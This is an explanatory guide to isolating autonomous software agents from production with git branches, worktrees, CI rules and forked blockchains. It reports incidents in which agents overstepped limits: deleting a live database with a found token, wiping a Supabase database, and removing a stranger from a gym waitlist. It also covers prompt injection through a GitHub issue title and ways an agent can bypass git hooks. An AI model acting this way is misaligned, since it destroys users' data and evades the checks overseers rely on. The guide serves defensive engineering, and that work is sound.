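# Isolating autonomous software agents from production systems with git branches, containers and forked blockchains

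## What separates an agent's workspace from production?

An autonomous software agent is a program driven by a language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. It carries out a task by running commands and using tools, and a person approves few or none of the steps. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called a harness or scaffolding, runs the commands the model writes and feeds back the results, and the model then writes the next command. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes tools, memory, permission boundaries and execution loops in this layer. NIST, the US standards agency, also defines an agent as a model combined with scaffolding in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), and adds that such systems can run "with little to no human oversight".

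In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe a typical job in which an agent adds a feature to a large repository, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to accept the change. A repository holds a program's source code and the history of changes to it. To do this job, the agent has to edit files, run programs and often download other people's software. With the same abilities, it could also delete files, break programs and send data out.

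A production system is a live system, the operator's own or somebody else's, where changes affect users, data or money. Software companies have long kept production separate from the machines where programmers try things out, and changes usually pass through one or more test stages before release. A separate workspace extends this practice to agents, which work fast and mostly unwatched.

The words "somebody else's" belong in the definition because of cases like one that ABC News reported in August 2026. According to a summary by Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. *AI Genie in the Wild*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes the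 agent's message that the system had no check on who cancels whose reservation, and that it had tried this on the person at the top of the list. Its user moved from fourth to third. Only a place in a gym class was at stake, but the missing check was enough to let the agent change a stranger's live records.

An isolation boundary is a technical limit on what an agent's actions can read or change. A common form is the sandbox, which NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* describes as a tightly controlled environment where a program gets only an essential set of permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. An instruction such as "do not touch the customer database" is not an isolation boundary, because it works only as long as the model follows it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies abroad,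 warns that agents may bypass such instructions to reach their objectives.

A credential is a password, token or key that lets its holder act on a system. Systems often accept a valid credential from anywhere, so an agent in an otherwise well-separated workspace can still change a live database if it has the password and a network connection. This is an example of a failure path, a route by which an isolated agent's actions still affect a production system. Promotion is the planned step that applies isolated work to production, such as a merge, a deployment or a live transaction. A promotion with an unnoticed fault can do as much damage as an unplanned change.

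### Four routes to production

The slowest route to production is a code release. An agent's edits don't affect users while they sit in a repository. They take effect when a person or an automated job builds the changed program and deploys it, which may be weeks after the agent has finished. The code then runs with whatever permissions the live program has. Before release, somebody can read or test the change and stop it if necessary.

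Commands take effect more quickly. An agent may delete a live file or alter a database, which is an organised store of records that programs search and update, such as a list of customers and what they owe. Requests to read or write a file go through the operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and mediates between all other programs. If the agent's account has permission, the kernel allows the command, whether or not it is sensible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with an agent that installs security patches and has write access across the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, erasing the record of who connected to the company's network.

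Network access lets an agent affect machines that its operator does not own. A web request can change a booking, an email can mislead its recipient, and an upload can publish a secret. The gym's waiting list changed this way. Limits on the agent's local files would not have prevented the change, because the agent did not need to damage anything on its own machine.

The last route is a signature that moves money. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in matching copies. A blockchain transaction is a cryptographically signed instruction from an account to change that ledger, for instance by paying someone. The signature is made with the account's private key, a secret number. In practice, a signature shows that a person or program had the key, though *Transactions*, a page of the developer documentation for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, describes it as confirming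 that the sender authorised the transaction. An agent that holds the key can spend what is in the account, and the network cannot distinguish a mistaken payment from an intended one.

These routes overlap. A signed transaction travels over a network, and released code may issue database commands. Distinguishing them is still useful because blocking one can leave the others open.

### Why a confirmed transaction generally stays confirmed

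A company can often repair mistakes made through the other routes. It can go back to the previous version of its program, and it can restore a deleted table if it has a recent backup. It cannot recall an email or a leaked password, but it can apologise for the email and change the password.

A blockchain has no operator who could restore an earlier copy. After the sender signs a transaction, the network's computers relay it until a validator, a participant that assembles new entries, includes it in a block. The other computers check the block and update their own ledgers. Ethereum then marks the block as "justified" and later as "finalized". According to *Transactions*, only an attack on the whole network costing many billions of dollars could change a finalized block. The company behind MetaMask, a widely used wallet program, tells its customers that confirmed transactions cannot be reversed.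 Normally, the sender can get the money back only if the recipient signs a new transaction returning it.

There have been exceptions. In 2016, after a theft from an investment fund called the DAO, most of the Ethereum community adopted new software that rewrote the balances. Buterin (2016) announced in *Hard Fork Completed* that the change had moved about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a contract from which investors could reclaim it, and that roughly 85% of the miners (who then assembled the blocks) had taken part. In April 2026, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a separate network anchored to Ethereum, took about 30,766 stolen ether out of a thief's account without the thief's signature. The council is a committee with emergency powers. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that it briefly replaced the contract that brings in messages from Ethereum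 with a version able to impersonate any sender, moved the funds to a frozen address, and restored the original contract. The recovered ether was worth about $71.1 million, out of a theft of $292 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

Both rescues followed very large thefts and needed people who controlled the network's rules. Several users who welcomed Arbitrum's intervention immediately asked what would stop the council from using the same power in a less clear case. Someone whose agent has sent a payment to the wrong address cannot count on a similar rescue.

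### Three questions about any copy

Each of the approaches examined here gives the agent a copy of something to work on. A git branch copies source code, a container supplies a separate place to run programs, and a forked blockchain copies the state of a live ledger. The word "isolated" covers all of them and hides how little they have in common, so it is more useful to put the same three questions to each:

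1. What does the approach copy?
2. What does the agent's workspace still share with the real system?
3. Which step carries the result to production?

An agent's mistakes are easy to undo when it changes only a copy, because its operator can throw the copy away. Working on a copy doesn't prevent leaks, though. A leaked copy of a customer list discloses as much as the original, and a copied password gives the same access. A boundary therefore has to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can change.

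An agent's mistakes can reach production through anything the workspace still shares with it. A test version of a website may have its own code and server but still connect to the live customer database, in which case a careless test deletes real customers' records. People tend to overlook such connections because the workspace looks complete. The promotion step determines who or what can still catch a fault and how much of the damage can be repaired afterwards. Restoring yesterday's website may take minutes, but a live payment cannot be undone, so it has to be checked before it is signed.

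### Accident, manipulation and overreach

An agent can do the same damage for different reasons. The simplest is an accident, in which the agent misreads an ambiguous request or runs a correct command in the wrong place. Nobody intended the damage, and nothing in the agent's instructions or the material it read directed it to cause harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call misreading human intent a common risk when people define tasks poorly.

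Manipulation requires an attacker, who can plant instructions in a web page or an email. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so it can treat the planted instructions as an order from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and call it "indirect" when the planted text is in material that the agent fetches for its task. The agencies give the example of an agent that monitors email, follows instructions in a phishing message and downloads malware.

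In the remaining cases, the agent pursues its assigned task beyond the limits set for it. One form is specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal terms of a goal but defeats its purpose. The agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a server's uptime and turns off security updates because they require restarts. NIST likewise separates adversarial data from the risk that "uncompromised models" cause harm by gaming a specification or pursuing misaligned objectives. It also lists models with deliberately planted backdoors, which are sabotaged before the agent starts work. Calling an agent's conduct deliberate here means that its actions and written output show it had registered the limit and went on anyway, which need not imply anything about an inner life.

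There is evidence that this happens, but little on how often. METR, a research group that tests AI models, has collected 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and scores each for deception and for overreach, or "how far beyond its intended scope the agent knowingly went". METR found elements of both in 25 cases. The agent never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But METR chose 18 of the cases from its own tests because they looked interesting, took 24 from public documents, mostly the developers' own, and received two from companies anonymously. Cases gathered this way show what agents have done but can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

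According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran seven models 122 times and found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, spread over 10 runs. They included contacting real people with malicious files. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19. The institute had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the agents did this without breaking out of their sandboxes. The rate of 10 runs in 122 is therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but the results are a fair warning about giving capable agents open internet access.

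Real incidents do not always fit a single category. The Australian Signals Directorate treats the gym booking as specification gaming, but it also lists ambiguous instructions among the things that make such behaviour more likely, and the user had asked whether he could move to the top of the list. Distinguishing the causes still helps in judging a boundary. A technical limit blocks a forbidden action whatever its cause, but the cause affects how hard the limit is tested. An accident tends to hit whatever is within easy reach, so even a modest barrier may be enough. A manipulated agent goes where an attacker directs it, quite possibly towards the credentials. An overreaching agent may try one way after another until it finds a gap.

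### An invented example: the lending service

The approaches can be compared on a single task at an invented company, a small lending service that takes deposits in ether, lends them out and pays the depositors interest. It has a code repository with the source of its website and smart contract, and a customer database with names, email addresses, loan terms and the interest credited so far. The smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. *Introduction to smart contracts*, another page of Ethereum's documentation, compares such a program to a vending machine because the right inputs guarantee a certain output. The company's contract holds 500 ether of deposits, roughly $1.2 million at the April 2026 price implied by The Block's figures.

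The company asks an agent to change how its service calculates interest. Deposits earn 5% a year, which the service currently adds once, at the end of the year. The company wants it to add a small part every day instead. On 500 ether, this raises a year's interest only slightly, from 25 ether to about 25.63. But if the agent forgets to divide the yearly rate by 365, the new code adds 5% a day and doubles every balance within fifteen days.

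The job requires adding the new formula to the smart contract and to the website, which shows customers their balance, and recalculating the interest figures in the database to match. Changing the live systems takes three credentials: a token for releasing the website, the database password, and the private key of the contract's administrator. Nobody can edit the contract's code in place, but the company built it so that a transaction signed with the administrator's key switches it to a new version of the calculation. Promoting the change to production therefore requires a website release, a database update and a signed transaction, each done separately. A faulty formula in the contract could pay out other depositors' ether before anyone signs a correction.

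## What does a separate git branch protect?

Most software projects use git to record the history of their source code. A developer saves work in steps called commits and can go back to any of them. A branch is a named line of commits that stays separate from the main line until somebody merges it. The lending service's agent can rewrite the interest formula on a branch while the main line keeps the working version.

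A branch separates changes to source code, but it doesn't limit the programs the agent runs. They can still open the same files and reach the same network. Docker, which makes container software, offers an option that puts an agent's work on its own branch. Docker's *Workspace trust* describes the option as "a workflow convenience, not a security boundary", because the agent still has access to the full repository. A branch becomes a firm barrier only when combined with rules on the server that holds the main branch.

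### How git stores commits and branches

For every commit, git stores a snapshot of the whole project rather than a list of edits. The introduction to branches in Git's online handbook follows a project with three files through its first commit:

1. The developer stages the files, which means choosing them for the next commit. Git stores each file's contents under a checksum, a 40-character code calculated from those contents.
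2. When the developer commits, git stores a list of the file names and the checksum that belongs to each.
3. Git then stores the commit itself, which holds a pointer to that list, the author's name and email address, and a message. Every later commit also has a pointer to the one before it, its parent.

The repository now contains five objects: three files, a list and a commit. A commit also has a checksum, calculated from everything in it, including its parent's checksum, so nobody can alter an old commit in place. Commands that "rewrite history" create new commits and leave the old ones in storage, at least for a while.

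A branch is a 41-byte file that holds the checksum of one commit and a line break. Creating a branch takes an instant because git doesn't copy the project. A pointer called HEAD marks the current branch, and each new commit moves that branch forward.

Suppose the lending service's branch `main` points to commit A. The agent creates a branch called `daily-interest`, which also points to A, and commits its new formula as B. Now `daily-interest` points to B and `main` still points to A. A release built from `main` contains the old formula, however many commits the agent adds to its own branch.

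### Rules on the server and rules on the agent's machine

A project usually has several copies of its repository, one on each developer's machine and one on a hosting service such as GitHub or GitLab. The team releases its software from the hosted copy. Developers and agents send their commits there by pushing them, and unless a rule prevents it, they can push straight to `main`.

Branch protection is a set of rules that the server applies to changes to a branch. Typically, the server rejects direct pushes to `main`, so changes must go through a pull request. It blocks the merge until someone other than the author has approved the request and the required tests have passed. It can also reject forced pushes, which replace a branch's history. An agent can still point `main` in its own copy of the repository at any commit, but doing so doesn't change `main` on the server.

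These rules work as long as the agent cannot change them, which depends on the agent's credential. With an administrator's token, an agent could switch the rules off, and some services let administrators merge without meeting them. An agent is safer with its own account that can push branches and open pull requests but cannot approve pull requests or change settings.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a further check in the hosted version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Git commands inside the agent's sandbox use a limited credential to connect to a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox. The proxy checks that the agent is pushing to the branch configured for its task before attaching the token that GitHub accepts. According to Anthropic, it also checks the destination repository. A push to `main` would fail at the proxy, before the server applied its own rules.

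Rules on the agent's own machine are weaker. Git can run scripts called hooks at certain points, such as just before a commit. A team might install a hook that runs the tests and stops the commit if one fails. This catches accidents, but an agent trying to finish its task can bypass the hook in any of three ways. If it has write access, it can edit the hook, which is an ordinary file. It can add `--no-verify` to the commit command. It can also make git take hooks from a different directory by changing a setting, as Git's hooks manual explains.

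### A wrong formula, caught in review

Suppose the lending service's agent forgets to divide the yearly rate by 365. It commits the formula on `daily-interest`, pushes the branch and opens a pull request. The server runs the existing tests, which pass because they only check that interest is never negative. A reviewer calculates the first day's interest by hand. On 500 ether of deposits at 5% a year, it should be about 0.07 ether, but the agent's code gives 25 ether, a whole year's interest. The reviewer closes the pull request and deletes the branch.

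The server's `main` has pointed to commit A throughout. Nobody has released a website, updated the database or signed a transaction, so every customer's balance is the same as before. This also depends on the agent having tested its code without the live database password, because a branch would not have stopped a test script from changing real balances.

The company can now add a test to check that a year's interest on 500 ether is between 25 and 26 ether, and have the server require it to pass. If another agent forgets the division, the test will fail before anyone reviews the code.

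If the reviewer had missed the mistake, git would still have had the old version. `git revert` adds a new commit that undoes an earlier one, so the team could have put the old formula back on `main` within minutes. Reverting would have restored only the source code, not the balances in the database or any ether depositors had already withdrawn.

### Separate worktrees for several agents

A repository normally has one working directory, and switching to another branch changes the files in it, which is a problem when several agents work at once. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) lists overwritten edits among the hazards of running coding agents in parallel, even when none is malicious. Suppose the lending service has a second agent redesigning the page that shows customers their balance. If both agents have the page open and save it, the later version erases the earlier one.

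A worktree is an extra working directory attached to the same repository, usually with its own branch. According to Git's worktree manual (2025), a new worktree shares everything with the repository except a few files such as HEAD and the index, which lists the staged changes. Hooks are among the shared parts, according to Git's manual on repository layout.

| Part | Separate or shared | What a careless change affects |
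|---|---|---|
| Working files | Separate | This worktree's files |
| HEAD and index | Separate | This worktree's next commit |
| Stored commits | Shared | The history that every worktree relies on |
| Branch names | Shared | Other agents' branches, which an agent can move or delete |
| Configuration | Shared by default | Git commands in every worktree |
| Hooks | Shared | Everybody's commits and pushes |

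Git normally lets only one worktree use a given branch at a time. OpenAI's *Worktrees*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, explains that a branch is a single name that moves with each commit, so some commits could get lost if two worktrees moved it independently.

Claude Code and the Codex app both have built-in support for worktrees. According to Anthropic's documentation, starting a Claude Code session with the `--worktree` option creates a directory and a new branch, which by default starts from the server's main branch rather than from the user's unfinished work. Sessions that a user dispatches from the program's overview screen move into their own worktrees before they edit files. Anthropic also describes a `/batch` command that divides one large change into 5 to 30 parts, each with its own worktree. The Codex app starts its worktrees without a branch, in a state called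 "detached HEAD", where HEAD points directly to a commit. When the work is ready to push, the user creates a branch and opens a pull request from it.

Worktrees share a disk, and git doesn't stop a program in one directory from writing to another. Claude Code adds its own checks. It blocks edits to the main checkout, which is the user's original working directory, and commands that run there or redirect git there. It also rejects commands whose text doesn't show where git would act. But Anthropic acknowledges that these checks don't track which files a shell command writes. A `cp` command can overwrite a file in the main checkout unless the user's permission settings or a sandbox prevent it.

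Worktrees also share the user's approvals. If a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the permission usually applies in the main checkout and every other worktree, and it remains after the worktree where it was given is deleted. Passwords are a little better separated, because a new worktree contains only files that git tracks and so lacks any password file the team keeps out of git. Users can have Claude Code copy such files in automatically, which makes testing easier but also gives the agent whatever access the passwords allow.

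When agents work in separate worktrees, their changes stay separate until somebody merges them. Git finds the last commit that two branches have in common and combines what each has changed since. If both changed the same lines, git reports a conflict and leaves a person or an agent to resolve it. Git cannot detect a conflict in meaning. For example, one agent might change a function to return a day's interest while another writes a page that expects it to return a year's. Because the edits are in different places, git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the page shows the wrong figure.

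Tests on the merged result can catch such mistakes. Zhao's system, Aegis OS, merges agents' copies in a similar way and can run a project's tests before accepting the result. In Zhao's own trial, it caught all ten conflicts of this kind, though ten is a small sample. In its training material, Anthropic recommends avoiding the problem by giving parallel agents tasks that touch different files and running tasks that share files one after another.

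### Why some agents cannot write to .git

The shared parts of a repository are in the `.git` directory. An agent that can write there can make other people's git commands run its own scripts. Suppose a planted instruction on a web page leads the lending service's agent to save a malicious script as a hook. The agent also delivers a correct interest formula. A developer reads the changes, finds nothing wrong and commits them. Git then runs the script with the developer's permissions, outside any sandbox that confined the agent.

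Reviewing the code does not reveal the script, because hooks are not part of any commit and so don't appear in a pull request. Docker warns that `git diff`, the usual command for viewing changes, doesn't show them either, so users have to check the hooks directory separately. The configuration file carries a similar risk because it can define filter drivers, which are shell commands that git runs on files as it checks them out. Anthropic made Claude Code skip a repository's own filter drivers when it creates a worktree, because anything that can write to the repository, "including Claude", could have put one there.

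Codex goes further by making `.git` and everything in it read-only in its default sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In a worktree, `.git` is a file giving the location of the real directory, so Codex protects that directory too. When OpenAI introduced the rule, it noted that `git commit` would fail by default, because a commit has to write to `.git`, and that Codex would need to ask for permission.

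According to Anthropic, its sandbox software has a narrower rule that blocks writes to the project's Git hooks and, unless the user changes a setting, to its Git configuration file. The rule lets an agent commit inside the sandbox but doesn't stop it from moving or deleting branches. Anthropic says Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses the same software and is off by default.

### How uncommitted work gets lost

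Git can restore only what it has stored, so it has no copy of edits that the developer never staged. `git reset --hard` returns tracked files to the last commit and discards every edit since. `git clean -f` deletes files that nobody has added to git. An agent may run either command, for example to start again after a failed attempt, and delete work that a person had left in the same directory.

Committed work is much easier to recover. Git keeps a log of the commits each branch has pointed to, so if an agent moves `daily-interest` back from B to A, a developer can look up B and restore it. Deleting the branch also deletes its log. The developer then has to find the commits, which no branch leads to, before git's periodic clean-up removes them. None of these local commands affects a copy on the server.

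A separate worktree protects the developer's uncommitted edits from a reset in the agent's directory, as long as git acts on that directory. If the worktree's `.git` file wrongly points to the main checkout, a reset run in the agent's directory discards the developer's edits. Claude Code checks for this fault and refuses to use a directory that has it.

Removing an agent's worktree can destroy its unfinished work. By default, Git refuses to remove a worktree that contains modified or new files, but `--force` overrides this. Claude Code prompts the user before it closes a session with unsaved work, and choosing removal deletes the directory, its branch and everything in them. The Codex app saves a snapshot before it cleans up a worktree. Its "Overwrite" function makes one checkout match another, so a user who picks the wrong direction could lose the newer version.

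OpenAI advises users to run Codex on a separate branch, to have no uncommitted changes when they hand over a task, and to commit often so that they can go back in small steps. In its "untrusted" approval mode, Codex also requires approval before it runs destructive git commands. Starting with no uncommitted changes takes a developer at most one commit, and it keeps their existing work recoverable whichever agent they use.

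## How can an agent working on a branch still damage production?

An agent can damage production while it works, because its commands take effect immediately, whichever branch it has checked out. It can also cause damage when its finished changes are promoted to the live system, because any faults in them are promoted too. Branch protection guards only one form of promotion, merging into the main branch, and has no effect on the commands the agent runs.

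A git branch doesn't limit which commands an agent can run. If the agent has a credential that the database or its hosting company accepts, it can delete the database from the `daily-interest` branch just as it could from `main`.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live service. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened next:

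1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match, and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk storage that the hosting company Railway provides for a database.
2. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
3. It sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the company's systems orders. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database.

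The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab, giving the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane's post predates the recovery, so its account of permanently lost reservations is out of date, but the weekend of emergency work did happen.

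Later reports disagree about which credential the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and used it to reach the database. Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token, and both print the command, which went to Railway's address. Railway (2026) also mentions "a long-lived account-scoped token" in its release notes. The AWS key is almost certainly a mistake. The agent had a token for the hosting account, which let it delete the disk that stored the database without needing the database's password.

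Crane and Railway also disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a safer token. Crane says every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered narrower tokens, some limited to a single project and environment, but the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Both sides agree that the token on the disk could do far more than manage web addresses.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. A model's explanation of its own action is generated text and may not give the real cause. The agent also quoted one of its standing rules, which forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Crane confirms that the rule matches Cursor's published instructions and the project's own. A model could have followed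 this rule exactly and still sent the request, because deleting a volume is not a git command.

Railway has since changed its API so that deletions wait 48 hours and customers can undo them, as they already could in its control panel. This change would have reduced the PocketOS case to a short outage. It doesn't help against an agent that has the database password and empties the tables, because that doesn't delete the volume.

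### A live database in the place of a disposable one

The PocketOS agent had to search for its credential, but in another case the developer had deliberately connected the agent to the live database. The project was a personal website hosted on Supabase, a database service. The developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database within ten minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* relies on that post and dates the case to 28 July 2026.

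The agent was using a tool called Prisma to repair the database's schema, the structure of its tables. Programmers change a schema through migrations, files of database commands that run in order, for example to add a column. To plan a new migration, older versions of Prisma replay all the earlier ones in a disposable "shadow database". The tool empties this database at the start of every run without asking, as Madden (2026) explains on behalf of Prisma's makers in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but hosting companies often don't allow that, so the user has to supply its address.

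The agent supplied the address of the live database. Prisma emptied it and began to rebuild the tables from an outdated folder of migrations. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report, says all 22 tables were affected and the lost data included nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 saved comparisons, and the site's users, reviews and likes. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared altogether because the old migrations did not include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild part of the site.

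The command was `prisma migrate diff`, and "diff" normally means a harmless comparison. A rule that stops commands containing words like "reset" or "drop" would not have stopped it. Antipov recommends requiring human approval for every `prisma migrate` command. That would have paused this one, but a user in a hurry might still have approved it because it looked like a comparison.

In another case, an agent asked to change one field dropped 87 tables. The settings file pointed at production. Madden blames such losses on the tool, not the agent, and argues that warnings don't help because agents look for a way past them. The tools' error messages even include the option that skips the warning. Prisma 8, which Madden is promoting, has no reset command or shadow database, and it won't run a migration on a database that isn't at the migration's exact starting point. Madden's argument is self-interested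 but sound up to a point, since a tired person could have put the same production address in the settings file. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the database's password from opening its own connection.

An agent can get production credentials without searching for them or being given them deliberately. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* traces a similar loss to a `.env` file, a settings file that programs read when they start. The session inherited live credentials from that file. Without it, the same command would have run against a database on the developer's own machine and done no harm. Wisp had limited its automated jobs to two safe Prisma commands on the production database, but the wipe came from an ordinary working session.

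### The lending service's clean branch

The lending service could lose its customer database in much the same way. Suppose the agent has written the correct interest formula on the `daily-interest` branch, in its own worktree.

1. A month earlier, a developer put the live database's address and password in the website's settings file while looking into a complaint, and forgot to take them out. Git doesn't track the file, but the company's coding tool copies it into each new worktree so that the tests will run.
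2. The agent runs the project's usual test command. To start from a known state, the command deletes every table in whatever database the settings file names, creates the tables again and adds three invented customers.
3. The tests pass, including the one that checks a year's interest on 500 ether.
4. The agent commits the formula, pushes the branch and opens a pull request.

An agent working on a branch can erase a company's real customer records and leave three fictitious customers on the live website, even when its pull request contains only a few correct lines. Git can show no other changes in the worktree, and `main` may not have moved.

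The 500 ether are still in the smart contract because the test command had no key that could move them. But the blockchain identifies depositors only by account number, so the company can't tell who they are. It also can't tell what its borrowers agreed to pay. Reverting the commit would only bring back the old formula. To recover the missing information, the company needs last night's backup, which doesn't include today's loans.

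### What a push sets in motion

After an agent pushes its branch, other machines may start running its code. A continuous integration (CI) pipeline is a set of automated jobs that build, test and sometimes deploy a program when its repository changes. On GitHub, files in the repository define these jobs and the events that start them. A job can start when somebody pushes code or opens a pull request. According to GitHub's documentation, it can also start when somebody creates, edits or deletes a comment on a pull request or an issue (a user's bug report or request). Many of these jobs run before anybody has read the code, because their purpose is to test it for the reviewer.

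Some jobs need credentials, which GitHub stores separately from the code and calls secrets. Whether a job receives them depends partly on where the branch is. Outside contributors normally work in a fork, their own copy of the repository on GitHub, while a project's own developers push branches to the original. awesome-copilot's *Triggers and Privilege* (2026), a security guide in a public collection of material for coding agents, sets out the difference:

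| Event | Who can cause it | Does the job receive secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Push to the repository | The project's collaborators | Yes |
| Pull request from a branch in the same repository | The project's collaborators | Yes |
| Pull request from a fork | Anyone | No, and its token can only read |
| Pull request from a fork, with the `pull_request_target` event | Anyone with a fork | Yes |

GitHub (2021) explained that the strict rule for forks protects public projects from malicious strangers. RunsOn, which sells a service for running such jobs, explains that a pull request can change the job files themselves, so anybody could add a line that prints the secrets. GitHub added the `pull_request_target` event because the strict rule also blocked harmless jobs, such as labelling a stranger's pull request. Jobs triggered by this event run with the original project's permissions, and awesome-copilot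 rates it as high risk.

An agent usually works under the more permissive rule. The lending service's agent pushes `daily-interest` to the company's own repository, so its jobs receive the same secrets as a colleague's would. The guide rates this as low risk on the assumption that collaborators are trustworthy. That assumption is unsafe for an agent that has just read a planted instruction on a web page. The agent could edit a job file on its branch and push it, and the pipeline would then send out a password the agent never had, without anyone having to approve the pull request first.

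GitHub has closed part of this gap. RunsOn reports that since June 2026, when a job opens or updates a pull request with GitHub's built-in job token, the resulting jobs wait until someone with write access approves them. This rule covers agents that run inside the pipeline, but not an agent on a developer's laptop that pushes with the developer's own token.

A team can better protect its important secrets by keeping them in a GitHub environment, which is a deployment target, such as staging or production, with its own rules. According to GitHub, a job can use an environment's secrets only if it refers to that environment and, where approval is required, only after a reviewer approves. The team can also limit which branches may deploy there. If the lending service put its website token in an environment reserved for `main`, no job on `daily-interest` could obtain it, whatever the agent wrote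 in the job file. GitHub warns teams that run jobs on their own machines that using an environment doesn't put those jobs in an isolated container.

### When the merge is also the release

Many teams have their hosting service deploy the program whenever the main branch changes, so an agent that can push to that branch can change production. Abdelwahab notes that on Railway, a member without administrator rights can't see the passwords in a restricted environment but can still deploy to it by pushing. In May 2026 Railway added an on/off switch for automatic deployment to every service connected to GitHub.

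Some hosting services build a temporary copy of the website, called a preview, for each pull request so that reviewers can try the changes. A preview is safe to break if it has its own database, but if somebody has given it the live database's password to make the pages look realistic, it runs unreviewed code on real customers' records.

Automatic deployment often includes database migrations, which are harder to undo than code changes. Suppose the lending service's agent writes a migration that recalculates the interest credited to each depositor but fails to divide the yearly rate by 365. The reviewer checks the website's formula, which is correct, and skims the migration. After the merge, the pipeline releases the website and runs the migration. The database now records about 342 ether of interest for a customer who deposited 10 ether 73 days ago and should have earned about 0.1.

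The team notices within minutes and reverts the commit. This removes the migration file from the project but doesn't undo the commands the database has already run, so the customer's record still shows 342 ether. The team can recalculate the figures from the deposits and their dates, which the migration didn't touch. If the migration had also deleted the dates, they would have to restore a backup and lose whatever customers had done since the backup was made.

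Experienced teams therefore split risky migrations into two releases. The first adds a new column for daily interest and leaves the old column in place. The second deletes the old column after the new code has worked for some weeks. Until then, the team can revert the website to the old code, which still works with the data.

Software can help reviewers find the dangerous steps. Prisma 8 labels each operation in a migration, so a pipeline can hold back those marked "destructive", such as deleting a column. These labels are less useful for catching the missing division, which writes the wrong number without deleting anything.

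### An issue title that reached the release credentials

A stranger can submit text that both starts a job and steers the agent running it. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, discovered this in early 2026. According to its *Post-mortem*, Cline had set up a job in December 2025 in which Claude read and sorted each new GitHub issue. The agent could run shell commands, and any GitHub user could open an issue, so an attacker could put a prompt injection in an issue title.

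The job could read the code and edit issues, but it couldn't push. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the nightly release job, which had the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Anyone who controlled the agent's commands could tamper with those files to run their own code in the release job.

A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline didn't respond until Khan made it public on 9 February, and then removed the job within half an hour. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. The management page it checked listed no active tokens.

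On 17 February somebody used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* attributes the theft to an unknown actor who "reportedly" used the route through the issue-sorting agent. The new version installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computer of anyone who installed or updated Cline. It was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that the package contained no malicious code, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish malicious code.

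Cline checked every change to its main branch over the whole period and found no unauthorised ones. The attacker didn't need to change the source code, because the publishing token worked without a merge. Cline has since stopped using shared temporary files in any job that handles publishing credentials, and has replaced its long-lived token with proof of identity that GitHub issues for each release. It also now tests that an old credential has stopped working instead of trusting a management page.

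### What a reviewer can catch

The last safeguard on a branch is often a person who reviews the code before it is merged. In the cases above, a reviewer would have had little to examine, because the PocketOS agent sent its request during the task, the Supabase wipe came from a planning command, and Cline's attacker never opened a pull request. The rate at which maintainers accept agents' pull requests would not show how well review works, because an accepted change may contain an unnoticed fault.

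The Financial Times reported that an AWS system was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without anyone intervening.

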